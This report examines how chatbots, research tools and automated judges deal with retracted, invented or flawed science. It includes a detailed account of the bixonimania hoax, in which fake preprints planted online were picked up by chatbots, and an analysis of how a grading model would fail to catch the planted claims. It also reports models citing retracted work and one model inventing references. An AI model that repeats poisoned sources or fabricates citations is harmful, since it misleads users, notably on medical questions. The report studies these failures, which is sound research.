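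On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of those by the other authors named Boldt. An average chatbot therefore flagged fewer than 25 papers correctly and about ten incorrectly, so at least 29% of the papers it flagged were sound.

The difference between 18% and 4.5% suggests that the chatbots were judging papers partly by their author. This is sensible for Boldt, half of whose papers on the list were retracted, but it relies on reputation rather than evidence about the individual paper, and here it led to about nine false accusations per chatbot. The difference also lends some support to the idea that the models in Thelwall's offline test relied on a general impression.

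Three months later, Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. Some answers had changed, and the chatbots had begun to hedge, describing papers as "high-risk" or worth checking again. Metze considers this hedging useless in practice. That seems a little harsh, since an accurate warning could prompt someone to check the journal's website. But it wouldn't help an automated judge that has to return a verdict by itself.

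### Asking about the science

People usually ask these tools about a subject without mentioning retraction. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a study in which Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues give a conflicting and much worse result for the same study, reporting that ChatGPT used retracted work without acknowledging the retraction in more than 70% of prompts. MIT Technology Review interviewed Gu, which is some reason to prefer its version, but 21 papers would be a small sample either way.

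Gu's group later ran a larger test. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question ("Which study concludes that...?") and put the questions to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3.

ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on a retracted paper and pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the study gives both figures). Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and mentioned the retraction 32 times. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, without a warning, but its count was low mostly because it invented its references in 82 answers. None of the three models called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

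In Yao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT gave an unprompted warning in over 60% of the answers that used a retracted paper, whereas GPT-4o-mini never did so in 6,510 reports. The tasks, as well as the models, may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues' questions require a model to identify a particular paper, and a model that searches for it may come across the retraction. The sample made this easier because they had found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retraction" or "retracted", so the word appeared in the title of either the paper or its notice.

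Tools made for research did worse on the imaging papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four of them questions based on Gu's 21 papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA (from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence) 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction.

### How a search can miss the retraction

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran small tests in 2025 that help to explain these failures. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, he compared a widely discussed retraction with a little-noticed one, both of papers published in 2020. The first paper, on mentoring in science, appeared in *Nature Communications* and drew formal critiques in other journals. The second was retracted by its authors and journal in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors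 in the analysis. It had one post on Retraction Watch, one brief comment on PubPeer and no mention in other journal articles.

Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the famous paper, but summarised the one that drew little attention without a warning. Tay suspects that the tool detects retractions from what citing papers say about them. If so, it will miss most retractions, since citing papers seldom mention them.

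Undermind, another research tool, by contrast missed the famous retraction and caught the quiet one, because only the quiet paper's title in its database included the word "RETRACTED". The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web at length, caught the quiet retraction from the Retraction Watch post. Web-based deep research tools had also flagged the famous one. The test covered only two papers, but it shows that a tool can detect a retraction through citing papers, database records or the open web, and that any of these can fail while another works.

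A tool can also rely only on its stored copy of a paper. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center searched for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. According to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, SciSpace offered what appeared to be the original PDF, not marked as retracted. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the article had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." The journal's website and PubMed displayed clear warnings, but the chat function apparently used only the paper's text.

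Elicit's copy of the same paper had "RETRACTED" throughout the text and across every page of the PDF, yet Elicit's summary did not mention the retraction. Tay found the same problem with uploaded files. He gave several tools two copies of a retracted paper, one clean and one with "RETRACTED" in bold across the page, and asked for summaries. ChatGPT running o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM summarised both without a warning. ChatGPT and Gemini could have searched the web, but did not check whether the paper was retracted. Tay notes that a tool may miss even the bold stamp unless someone asks about a retraction.

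Even when a judge receives a paper with a retraction stamp, it may need an instruction to look for the stamp. Thelwall's offline models had such an instruction. His set of sound papers accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models detected the label in eight of nine cases when they received the full text.

### What the tool makers have changed

Some companies have started using retraction databases to filter out retracted papers. Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, told MIT Technology Review that its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently. The company now combines data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited 5 of the 21 imaging papers, down from 18. The Graz team tested a July version, so Consensus's poor result in that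 study may predate some of this improvement.

Elicit said that it removes papers which OpenAlex marks as retracted, and that it was still adding other sources. OpenAlex seems a good place to start, since it had marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up. But those papers had been retracted for at least two years, so the figure does not measure how quickly OpenAlex marks new retractions. Ai2 said in 2025 that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied only that it did not claim to be completely accurate.

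Two established citation databases exclude retracted papers from their AI assistants. Clarivate says in *Retraction awareness* that its Web of Science Research Assistant leaves them out of its answers, and Tay found that Scopus AI had left the famous retracted paper out of its results without notice. Clarivate has also added Retraction Watch data to EndNote, a reference manager, which now warns authors when they insert a retracted paper into a manuscript.

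Excluding retracted papers suits a tool that summarises evidence, but it can be unhelpful to someone who asks about a retracted paper itself. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that general chatbots label such papers clearly, because people may have historical or methodological reasons to read them. Tay proposes removing them by default, with an optional mode that marks each citation of a retracted paper and gives the model the retraction notice. He would have ordinary software add the mark, because the model might omit it.

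*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes that benchmarks for AI research systems should penalise them for relying on retracted papers, using this score:

Retraction-aware score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim)

(If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is 1.) A program can compute the score from retraction databases, without relying on a model's memory. An answer with twenty supporting citations, one of them retracted and unlabelled, would score 0.95. That is generous if the answer's main conclusion comes from the retracted paper, because the score weights all supporting citations equally. According to the proposal, most systems will score highly on ordinary questions, and the score should be useful mainly on contested or fraud-prone topics.

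None of the systematic tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Even Thelwall's April 2026 study used open-weight models from the previous year, and the Graz team did not test paid versions, which may search more thoroughly. The most recent evidence is two examples from October 2026, reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026). McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher, and described it as peer-reviewed, but the journal had retracted it in April 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how the molecule TIGIT regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

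McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the version of ChatGPT or report how many questions they tried, so we can't tell from their examples how common the problem still is. But they had asked for trustworthy research, which is about as close as users are likely to get to asking about retraction without using the word.

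## An invented eye disease that chatbots repeated

Most of the retracted papers in these tests read like ordinary science. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made up an eye disease called bixonimania and posted two papers about it. These papers, by contrast, were full of jokes and open admissions that the work was fake. Several chatbots described the disease as real, and so did a journal article.

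### From a blog post to a retraction

Osmanovic Thunström taught students in medicine and psychology, and found that few of them understood where language models get their information. As she told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she wanted an example they could follow from a passing mention on the web to a "full-blown disease" in a chatbot's answers. She knew that developers train models on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and expected that a university researcher would count as a better source than a company. So she invented a researcher named Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates roughly as "lying loser". She also made up the researcher's employer, Asteria Horizon University, and the city it was in, Nova City, California.

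The first blog post about the disease appeared on Medium on 16 March 2024. Two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review, followed on Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, describes a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink, affects about one person in 90,000 and may come from blue light. It also presents a program that detects the disorder with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reports a trial in which people spent up to twelve hours a day near a blue lamp for four weeks, and the pigment around their eyes increased by 15%.

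Chatbots soon began describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports several answers from April 2024 that the journal *Nature* later published. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

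Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease. They are weak evidence, since a model may accept any name it is given. Answers to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light are stronger evidence, because nobody had used the word "bixonimania" before the hoax, so a chatbot that brought it up unprompted must have got it from the planted text. However, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the models first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours at a screen.

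Some of the chatbots' April answers may have come from the blog posts alone, because the first fake preprint was online for only the last few days of that month. The chatbots probably found the word by searching the web, since it was coined in mid-March and could hardly have been in their training data by April. So the hoax seems to be better evidence about retrieval than about training, even though Osmanovic Thunström designed it to teach students about training data.

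In November 2024 the disease appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. Three dermatologists in India had studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

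*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication, after *Nature* asked about it. According to the retraction notice, the article contained three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and the editorial staff no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision.

*Nature* published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on 7 April. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, and the first is no longer online either. The server's notice, *Withdrawn* (2026), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content", which was already evident from the methods section two years earlier.

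### The clues in the preprints

News reports tend to run the two preprints together, but they contain different clues, and the dermatologists cited the one with fewer admissions.

| Sign that the work was fake | First preprint | Second preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that "this entire paper is made up" | In the results | None |
| Disease described as invented | In the discussion and conclusions | None |
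| Participants described as invented | "totally made up individuals" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Joke in the title | None | "r-BS design" |
| Impossible skin types | None | Types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI |
| Blue light defined as 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red | In the abstract | In the abstract |
| Funding | Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery" | The same |
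| People thanked | Ross Geller, from the sitcom *Friends*, and a professor with a lab on the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the sitcom *Silicon Valley* |
| Reference labelled as fictional | One | None |

The second preprint also has a fault that would have let a statistician reject its trial without recognising the references to *The Simpsons*. The trial is described as randomised, meaning that chance decides who goes into which group, so two groups of 50 should start out much alike. But the table of starting measurements gives an average pinkness score of 7 in one group and 4 in the other, with *p* < 0.001. Proper randomisation would almost never produce a gap like that.

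Bixonimania was the reverse of an ordinary retraction, where the paper's text can look fine while the journal's records show the problem. Anyone who checked the second preprint's status between 6 May 2024 and 9 April 2026 would have found no withdrawal, only the server's standard label that the paper had not been peer reviewed. But careful reading of the full text would have been enough to reveal the problem, so the limit on content-only judging does not apply to a case like this.

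Since the withdrawal, the server's page has shown the warning but not the preprint's text, which included the jokes. A stored copy of the preprint still contains the jokes and doesn't show the warning.

### What a judge would have seen

Nobody tested an automated judge on bixonimania, so this part is analysis, not a test result. It traces the false claim from a chatbot's answer back to the preprint, and then to the article that cited the preprint.

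Suppose that in May 2024 a judge had to grade the answer that bixonimania comes from too much blue light, with nothing but the answer to go on. The claim sounds plausible, and the two-month-old disease would have been too new to appear in the judge's training data. The best clue would have been the name, which Osmanovic Thunström's team chose because doctors use "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions. The judge could also have flagged the answer because it did not recognize the disease. That would have been correct here, but the same rule would wrongly flag real diseases that are rare or newly described. A web search might have made the judge more likely to accept the answer, because it would have turned up a blog and two scientific-looking papers that supported it.

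The judge might also receive the passage behind the answer. If that passage were the first preprint's abstract, an answer saying that bixonimania is rare, turns the eyelids pink and may be linked to blue light would get a perfect faithfulness score, as the answer about the retracted blood-pressure trial did.

The abstract contains no admission that the disease is invented, nor do most other parts of the preprints. If the abstract and each headed section of the main text count as one part each, the words "made up" or "fictional" appear in four of ten parts of the first preprint and three of twelve parts of the second. A RAG system selects the parts that best match the question, and a question about what the disease is or what causes it will tend to match the abstract and introduction, which contain no admission in either paper. A judge given only the abstract would have the best chance of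 detecting the problem from the wavelengths, if it could recognise that light at 700 nanometres is not blue.

A judge given the full first preprint would have had all the information it needed, but whether it used that information would depend on its instructions. A grounding check that looks for a sentence to support each claim would still find one in the abstract, and could return a perfect score without considering the admission in the results. Broader instructions might not be enough either, since Elicit missed a retraction stamped on every page. A direct question, such as whether the study took place, would give a judge a much better chance.

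The *Cureus* article would have been the hardest of the four for a judge to catch. As far as anyone has shown, its 250 patients were real, and the authors gave an ethics approval number and described their equipment down to the camera model. Only one sentence mentions bixonimania, and nothing around it hints at a joke. To catch the error, a judge would have had to notice reference 4, open it and read past the abstract. Its title includes "r-BS design", but medical titles contain so many abbreviations that this one is easy to miss. Peer review would have counted in the article's favour, as would a search for retractions before 30 March 2026.

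After that date a status check works, but it treats every claim in the article alike. Banchhor and colleagues also found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. That result would be the same without the sentence on bixonimania, whereas an answer that calls bixonimania an emerging condition is wrong if the disease isn't real. A judge that looks only at retraction status would flag an answer citing the article for either claim. It might be right to flag both, because the editors doubted the provenance of the whole article, but they did not identify anything wrong with the patient data.

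The citation is good evidence that the dermatologists did not read the preprint closely. Several commentators suspect that they used AI to find it, but the citation does not prove this, because people copied references without reading them long before chatbots existed.

### False claims in clinical style

Osmanovic Thunström made her fake research look real on the theory that models would trust it more. Her hoax can't test that theory, because the chatbots also picked up her blog posts. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York and elsewhere published a more systematic test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026.

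The researchers gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false medical information. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes three sources for the prompts: health talk from public forums and social media, real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation each, and 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked.

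The models accepted errors in the discharge notes more often than errors in the social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

That goes a bit further than this comparison allows, because the notes and the forum posts differed in their claims as well as their style. People have often publicly rebutted health rumours on social media, and a model may have been trained on those rebuttals, whereas nobody has rebutted a false instruction that a researcher inserted into one patient's discharge note. To isolate the effect of style, the same false claim would have to appear in both kinds of text.

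Another part of the study comes closer to that, because it varied the argument made for a claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models became more sceptical of misinformation when it was presented with most of the common logical fallacies tested. In the pooled results, two fallacies made models less sceptical: the slippery slope, which predicts that a small step will lead to disaster, and the appeal to authority, which asks people to believe a claim because an expert endorses it. The appeal to authority also made models more credulous about the simulated cases. Larger models tended to accept less misinformation, with exceptions.

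*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion. It found that misinformation in users' own questions reduced accuracy most when the tone was assertive. Proprietary models were more accurate to begin with, but definitive, authoritative misinformation swayed them more than it did other models.

Both studies tested models' responses to medical prompts, and neither asked a model to grade another model's answer, but developers build judges from the same kinds of models. If the weakness carries over, a judge would be more likely to accept bixonimania as real when an answer cites the *Cureus* article than when it cites a forum post, although the article had no better evidence for the disease.

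### Later answers and the ethics of the hoax

Two years after the hoax, ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania were still inconsistent. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 its answer to *Nature* was that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When asked again a few days later, it treated the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had improved at giving safe and accurate medical information. Two answers are too few to show how often ChatGPT was wrong, but a judge that changed its verdict like this would be hard to use.

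Several chatbots began to give correct answers after *Nature* published its report. By then there were many articles about the hoax online, and the disease had its own Wikipedia page, so a model could answer correctly by finding this coverage, without detecting anything odd about the preprints. Bixonimania is therefore now close to useless as a test of whether a model can detect an invented source by reading it.

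The hoax also raises an ethical problem. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, questioned whether the researchers should have left the preprints online. Someone who asked a chatbot about sore eyes would never have seen the clues that protected people who read the papers. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that her team had tried to make the project as ethical as possible and had consulted physicians, patients and anyone else who could help limit the harm.

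That is a reasonable defence of how the team set up the hoax, but it doesn't really answer Reuther's question about how long to leave it running. The team could have labelled the preprints as fake in the summer of 2024, once chatbots had begun to repeat them. That would have cut the experiment short, but it might also have spared the dermatologists their retraction.

Osmanovic Thunström also warned that other people could plant false information in the same way for malicious ends. They would have no reason to include obvious signs of a hoax, such as thanking the crew of the Enterprise.

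## Looking for fraud and error in the text of a paper

Real fraud and honest mistakes rarely come with an admission like those in the bixonimania preprints, so a content-only judge has to find the fault on its own. Recent models are good at finding broken proofs, but there is much less evidence that they can recognise invented data. Some models also report an error in nearly every paper they check.

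### What a reader needs to find a fault

A broken proof is the easiest fault to find from the text, because the whole argument is on the page. A reader can find most other faults only by doing a calculation or comparing the paper with something else.

| Fault | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|
| False step in a proof | The proof |
| Different values in the text and the tables | The paper |
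| Implausible differences between groups at the start of a trial | The table of starting measurements and a calculation |
| Machine-paraphrased wording | The text |
| Copied wording | The earlier paper it came from |
| Wrong genetic sequence for a laboratory reagent | A sequence database |
| Reused or altered image | The figures, and often other papers' figures |
| Plausible invented data | The raw data or laboratory records |
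| Faked peer review or a missing licence | An investigation |

Many retractions involve faults from the lower half of the table. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to a training collection, the retraction notices cite duplicated or manipulated images for 17% and duplicate publication for 10%. A judge that reads only the text of a single paper is unlikely to detect either.

Attempts to disguise copied text sometimes leave traces. Paraphrasing software that swaps synonyms might turn "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". Oppenlaender describes such "tortured phrases" as machine-generated paraphrases meant to evade plagiarism detection. No specialist would write them, so they are a strong clue to how someone produced the text, but they don't show whether the data are real.

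Detecting implausible statistics requires calculation. In the second bixonimania preprint, two supposedly randomised groups differed far too much at the start. Researchers can check for this systematically with a method developed by the anaesthetist John Carlisle. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied it to 568 randomised trials from all areas of medicine. The method uses the published averages and spreads to calculate how surprising the difference between the groups is for each starting measurement, such as age or weight, then combines the results into one number per trial. If the randomisation worked, that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values near 0 mean that the groups are suspiciously alike, and values near 1 that they are suspiciously different.

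By chance, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end of the range from 0 to 1, but Klang and Olsson found that 26.2% did. The number was 0.999 or higher in 53 trials, whereas chance would produce about one such trial in a thousand.

The method has exposed serious problems before. Carlisle applied it to one researcher's trials in 2012, and an investigation of that researcher led to 172 retractions. But an extreme value can have an innocent cause. Authors sometimes confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, and allowing for that lowers the share from 26.2% to 20.6%. The basic calculation also treats starting measurements as independent, though they can be related, as height and weight are. When Klang and Olsson assumed a very strong correlation (0.8) between all the measurements in a trial, the share fell to 9.2%, about what chance would produce. So an extreme value is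 a good reason to ask for a trial's raw data, but it isn't enough to call the trial fraudulent.

### Finding errors that authors have admitted

To measure how well a model finds errors, researchers need papers with known errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) introduces WithdrarXiv-Check, a benchmark built from papers that their authors withdrew from arXiv, a public preprint server. Authors usually leave a comment explaining why they withdrew a paper.

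Zhang and Abernethy started with 6,018 papers whose comments were categorised as critical errors. Many comments were too vague to use, so they had a language model pick out those that named the error, which left 2,190. They then checked these by hand and removed, among others, papers whose fault a reader probably could not find in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or an error in an earlier paper, which left 1,225. The benchmark therefore tests only faults that are likely to be visible, which makes it a favourable test for content-only judging.

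The researchers tested five models from spring 2025 on a random fifth of the set, 245 papers, about half of them in mathematics. Each model listed up to five of the most critical problems in each paper. The models had no web access, because a search might have turned up the authors' comments. Two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared each listed problem with the author's stated error. The tested model scored a hit only if both agreed that it had found exactly that error.

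| Model | Hit rate from the PDF | Hit rate from the LaTeX source | Average share of reported problems that both judges accepted as real (PDF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 50.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 34.7% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 38.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 24.1% | 36.4% |

LaTeX is the typesetting code behind most mathematics papers, and it preserves formulas exactly. Claude scored low mainly because it reported no problem in 65% of the PDFs.

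These figures depend heavily on the two judges. On the PDFs, o3's hit rate would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge, but 50.2% with o3 judging its own answers. In one case, an author had attributed the error to equation 13, and the tested model had found a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that the two were the same equation. The last column of the table is even less reliable, because no expert checked which of the reported problems were real.

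The benchmark also contains no sound papers, so it cannot show how often a model would accuse one.

The best evidence that models have improved a lot since then comes from a similar benchmark, SPOT. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, including 37 in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 mismatches in data. The best model, again o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one of those errors.

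A year later, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

PAT divides a paper into parts and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate reviewing programs check each part with the whole paper as context, and a final program merges their reports and uses Google to remove invented references and theorems. The extra effort helps because a model reading a long proof in one go tends to accept difficult steps without checking them. In a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, the plain model accepted a false claim, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated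 the main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside the 21.1% from 2025, but that figure covers every type of error in SPOT. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of errors when allowed four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, though a human checked each grade. PAT could in principle have found a withdrawal notice through Google. Still, 26 out of 29 is a very good result, and it suggests that a developer can now expect a well-built judge to catch most serious errors in proofs.

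False positives remain a problem. Before the test, Google had offered earlier versions of PAT to authors submitting to two computer science conferences. Among authors who answered a survey, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other rated the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. One of their most common complaints was that the tool had labeled a correct proof or argument as incorrect.

Neither benchmark says much about fraud. Both consist of errors that authors admitted, and people who invent data seldom write in to say so.

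### Asking for a review or asking for errors

Models find fewer errors when their task is to write an ordinary review. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran four automated reviewing systems on papers from WithdrarXiv-Check. Their own system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4, did best, but its reviews named the author's stated error in just 16.1% of cases. The rates for the other three were between 2.4% and 9.0%.

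Exact matching can be too strict when an author's comment is vague. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The review also questioned Lemma 9, but the judge did not count this as a match. When Teo and colleagues also counted complaints similar to the author's, their system's rate rose to 26.1%, well below o3's rate when Zhang and Abernethy simply asked it for the most critical problems. The two studies used different models, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.

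Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, makes a cleaner comparison by changing the instructions while keeping the models and papers the same. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers, for instance by reversing a stated trend so that it contradicted the paper's tables. Two older open-weight models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for a normal review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's numbers, figures and claims. With the normal instructions, neither model caught any of the reversed trends.

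The models' overall grades were even less informative. Human reviewers had given the unaltered papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 if they were clearly rejected and 6.8 if they were clearly accepted. The models' averages fell between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. A developer who wants a judge to catch errors should therefore ask for errors directly rather than rely on an overall grade.

### Screening for the style of a paper mill

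Paper mills produce papers in bulk, often by changing the disease or gene in a standard template. A judge can look for signs of a shared template even when each paper is plausible by itself.

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a model to recognise the style of paper-mill writing from titles and abstracts. They used BERT, an older and fairly small language model that researchers often retrain to sort text. They trained it on 2,202 retracted cancer papers listed in the Retraction Watch database as paper-mill products, and an equal number of presumably genuine papers. The model scores each sentence for how closely it resembles paper-mill writing, then averages the scores.

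On 551 papers held back from training, the model classified 91% correctly. It caught 87% of the paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. The team then tested it on 3,094 suspected paper-mill papers from a separate collection, compiled by volunteers who look for manipulated images, and 3,100 new genuine papers. It classified 93% correctly. It again caught 87% of the suspected papers but wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones.

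Perhaps the most persuasive check used 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found faults such as wrong genetic sequences or misidentified cell lines. The model flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about those faults.

Scancar and colleagues then ran the model on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

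Some flags would be false, so this does not mean that paper mills wrote a tenth of cancer research. Scancar and colleagues calculate that about 30% of the flags would be false if 10% of cancer papers came from mills. In a field where only 3% of papers came from mills, the same error rates would make about 60% of the flags false.

The real error rates may also be worse, because the genuine papers in the tests were unusually easy to tell apart from paper-mill products. To avoid including undetected fakes, the team took the genuine papers from leading journals such as *Cell*, highly cited Taiwanese research, and research from Sweden, Finland and Norway. An honest but routine hospital study may look much more like a template than a paper in *Cell* does.

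This matters most for authors in China, since the model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers. Scancar and colleagues argue that it is not simply detecting a Chinese writing style, because it wrongly flagged few papers and missed many Chinese paper-mill papers. But the only papers from Chinese institutions that they deliberately added to the genuine training set came from four elite journals. With so few ordinary Chinese papers to test the model on, a tendency to flag them wrongly would hardly have shown up.

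In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) used a tougher comparison, pairing 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, nearly always on the same topic. A model using five measures of obscure writing, such as jargon and abstraction, classified 60.7% of the papers correctly, where guessing would get 50%. His best model, which used thousands of common words and two-word phrases, reached 75.6%.

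The gap between these results and those of Scancar and colleagues suggests that close matching removes much of the apparent skill, though the comparison isn't exact, since Markowitz studied fraud in general and a lone fraudster does not need a template. On average, the fraudulent papers still used fewer adjectives than the genuine ones, which Markowitz thinks may reflect a lack of detail in accounts of research that did not happen as described. They were also slightly easier to read, the opposite of what he had predicted from earlier work.

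Even an accurate measure of resemblance would not prove that a paper came from a mill. Scancar and colleagues point out that a flagged paper may be original work that a mill copied, or may be by an honest researcher who used a paper-mill article as a model. BERT's flags also come without an explanation that people could check. Three journals use the tool on new submissions, but people make the final decisions and never reject a paper because of the flag alone. The journals don't tell authors about flags, to keep mills from adjusting their templates.

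An automated judge without such a second stage would have to treat the flag as weak evidence, perhaps combining it with signs from outside the text, such as paper mills' habit of citing their own papers.

### A flag on nearly every paper

A judge could also check a paper for errors instead of looking for a particular style. Thelwall tried this as a follow-up to his test of whether models know about retractions. He gave the same three offline models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors" in its research methods. He told them not to mention errors they were unsure about.

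The models still reported clear errors. Gemma 3 27B reported them in at least 97% of the articles it assessed in every journal. GPT OSS 120B ranged from 58% in *Humanities* to 95% in *Sustainability*, and DeepSeek R1 70B from 58% to 86%. The choice of model affected the rate much more than the choice of journal, which suggests that the rates reflect the models' tendency to report errors more than the quality of the papers.

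The value of such a flag depends on how much more often a model flags bad papers than ordinary ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = (share of bad papers flagged) ÷ (share of ordinary papers flagged)

Multiplying the odds that a paper is bad by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. GPT OSS flagged 91% of the articles in *Agronomy*. Nobody has measured what share of bad papers it flags, but that share cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio is at most 1/0.91, or about 1.1. If one paper in a hundred is bad, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and at most 1.1 to 99 after it, so the chance that the paper is bad rises from 1% to at most about 1.1%.

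The same calculation works for the models that screen writing style, although each study means something different by a bad paper.

| Screen | Bad papers flagged | Other papers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged paper is bad, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS, "clear errors" in *Agronomy* | At most 100% | 91% | At most 1.1 | At most 1.1% |
| Markowitz, best model | 77% | 26% | 3 | 3% |
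| Scancar and colleagues, held-back papers | 87% | 4.4% | 20 | 17% |
| Scancar and colleagues, separate collection | 87% | 0.9% | 100 | 50% |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic for ordinary papers because of how the team chose the genuine ones.

A pass from GPT OSS might be more informative than a flag. If the model flagged 99% of bad papers, the 9% of *Agronomy* articles that it passed would have about a ninth of the original odds of being bad. But if it flagged only 91% of bad papers, a pass would not change those odds.

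### Real but minor errors

Some of the models' apparent false alarms may be correct, because published papers contain plenty of real mistakes.

Thelwall's own spot check of 30 articles gives this some support. He found that some of the reported errors did not exist, while others were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" instead of "decreasing". In two articles the criticism was plausible but too complex for him to be sure.

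Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, provide stronger support, using a newer model and a second pass to remove false reports. Their checker, which runs on GPT-5, reported at least one objective mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. The researchers examined 316 of these reports, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most of the mistakes were minor. (They checked the reports themselves, and chose papers in which the tool had reported something potentially serious, so the figure may not hold for every paper.)

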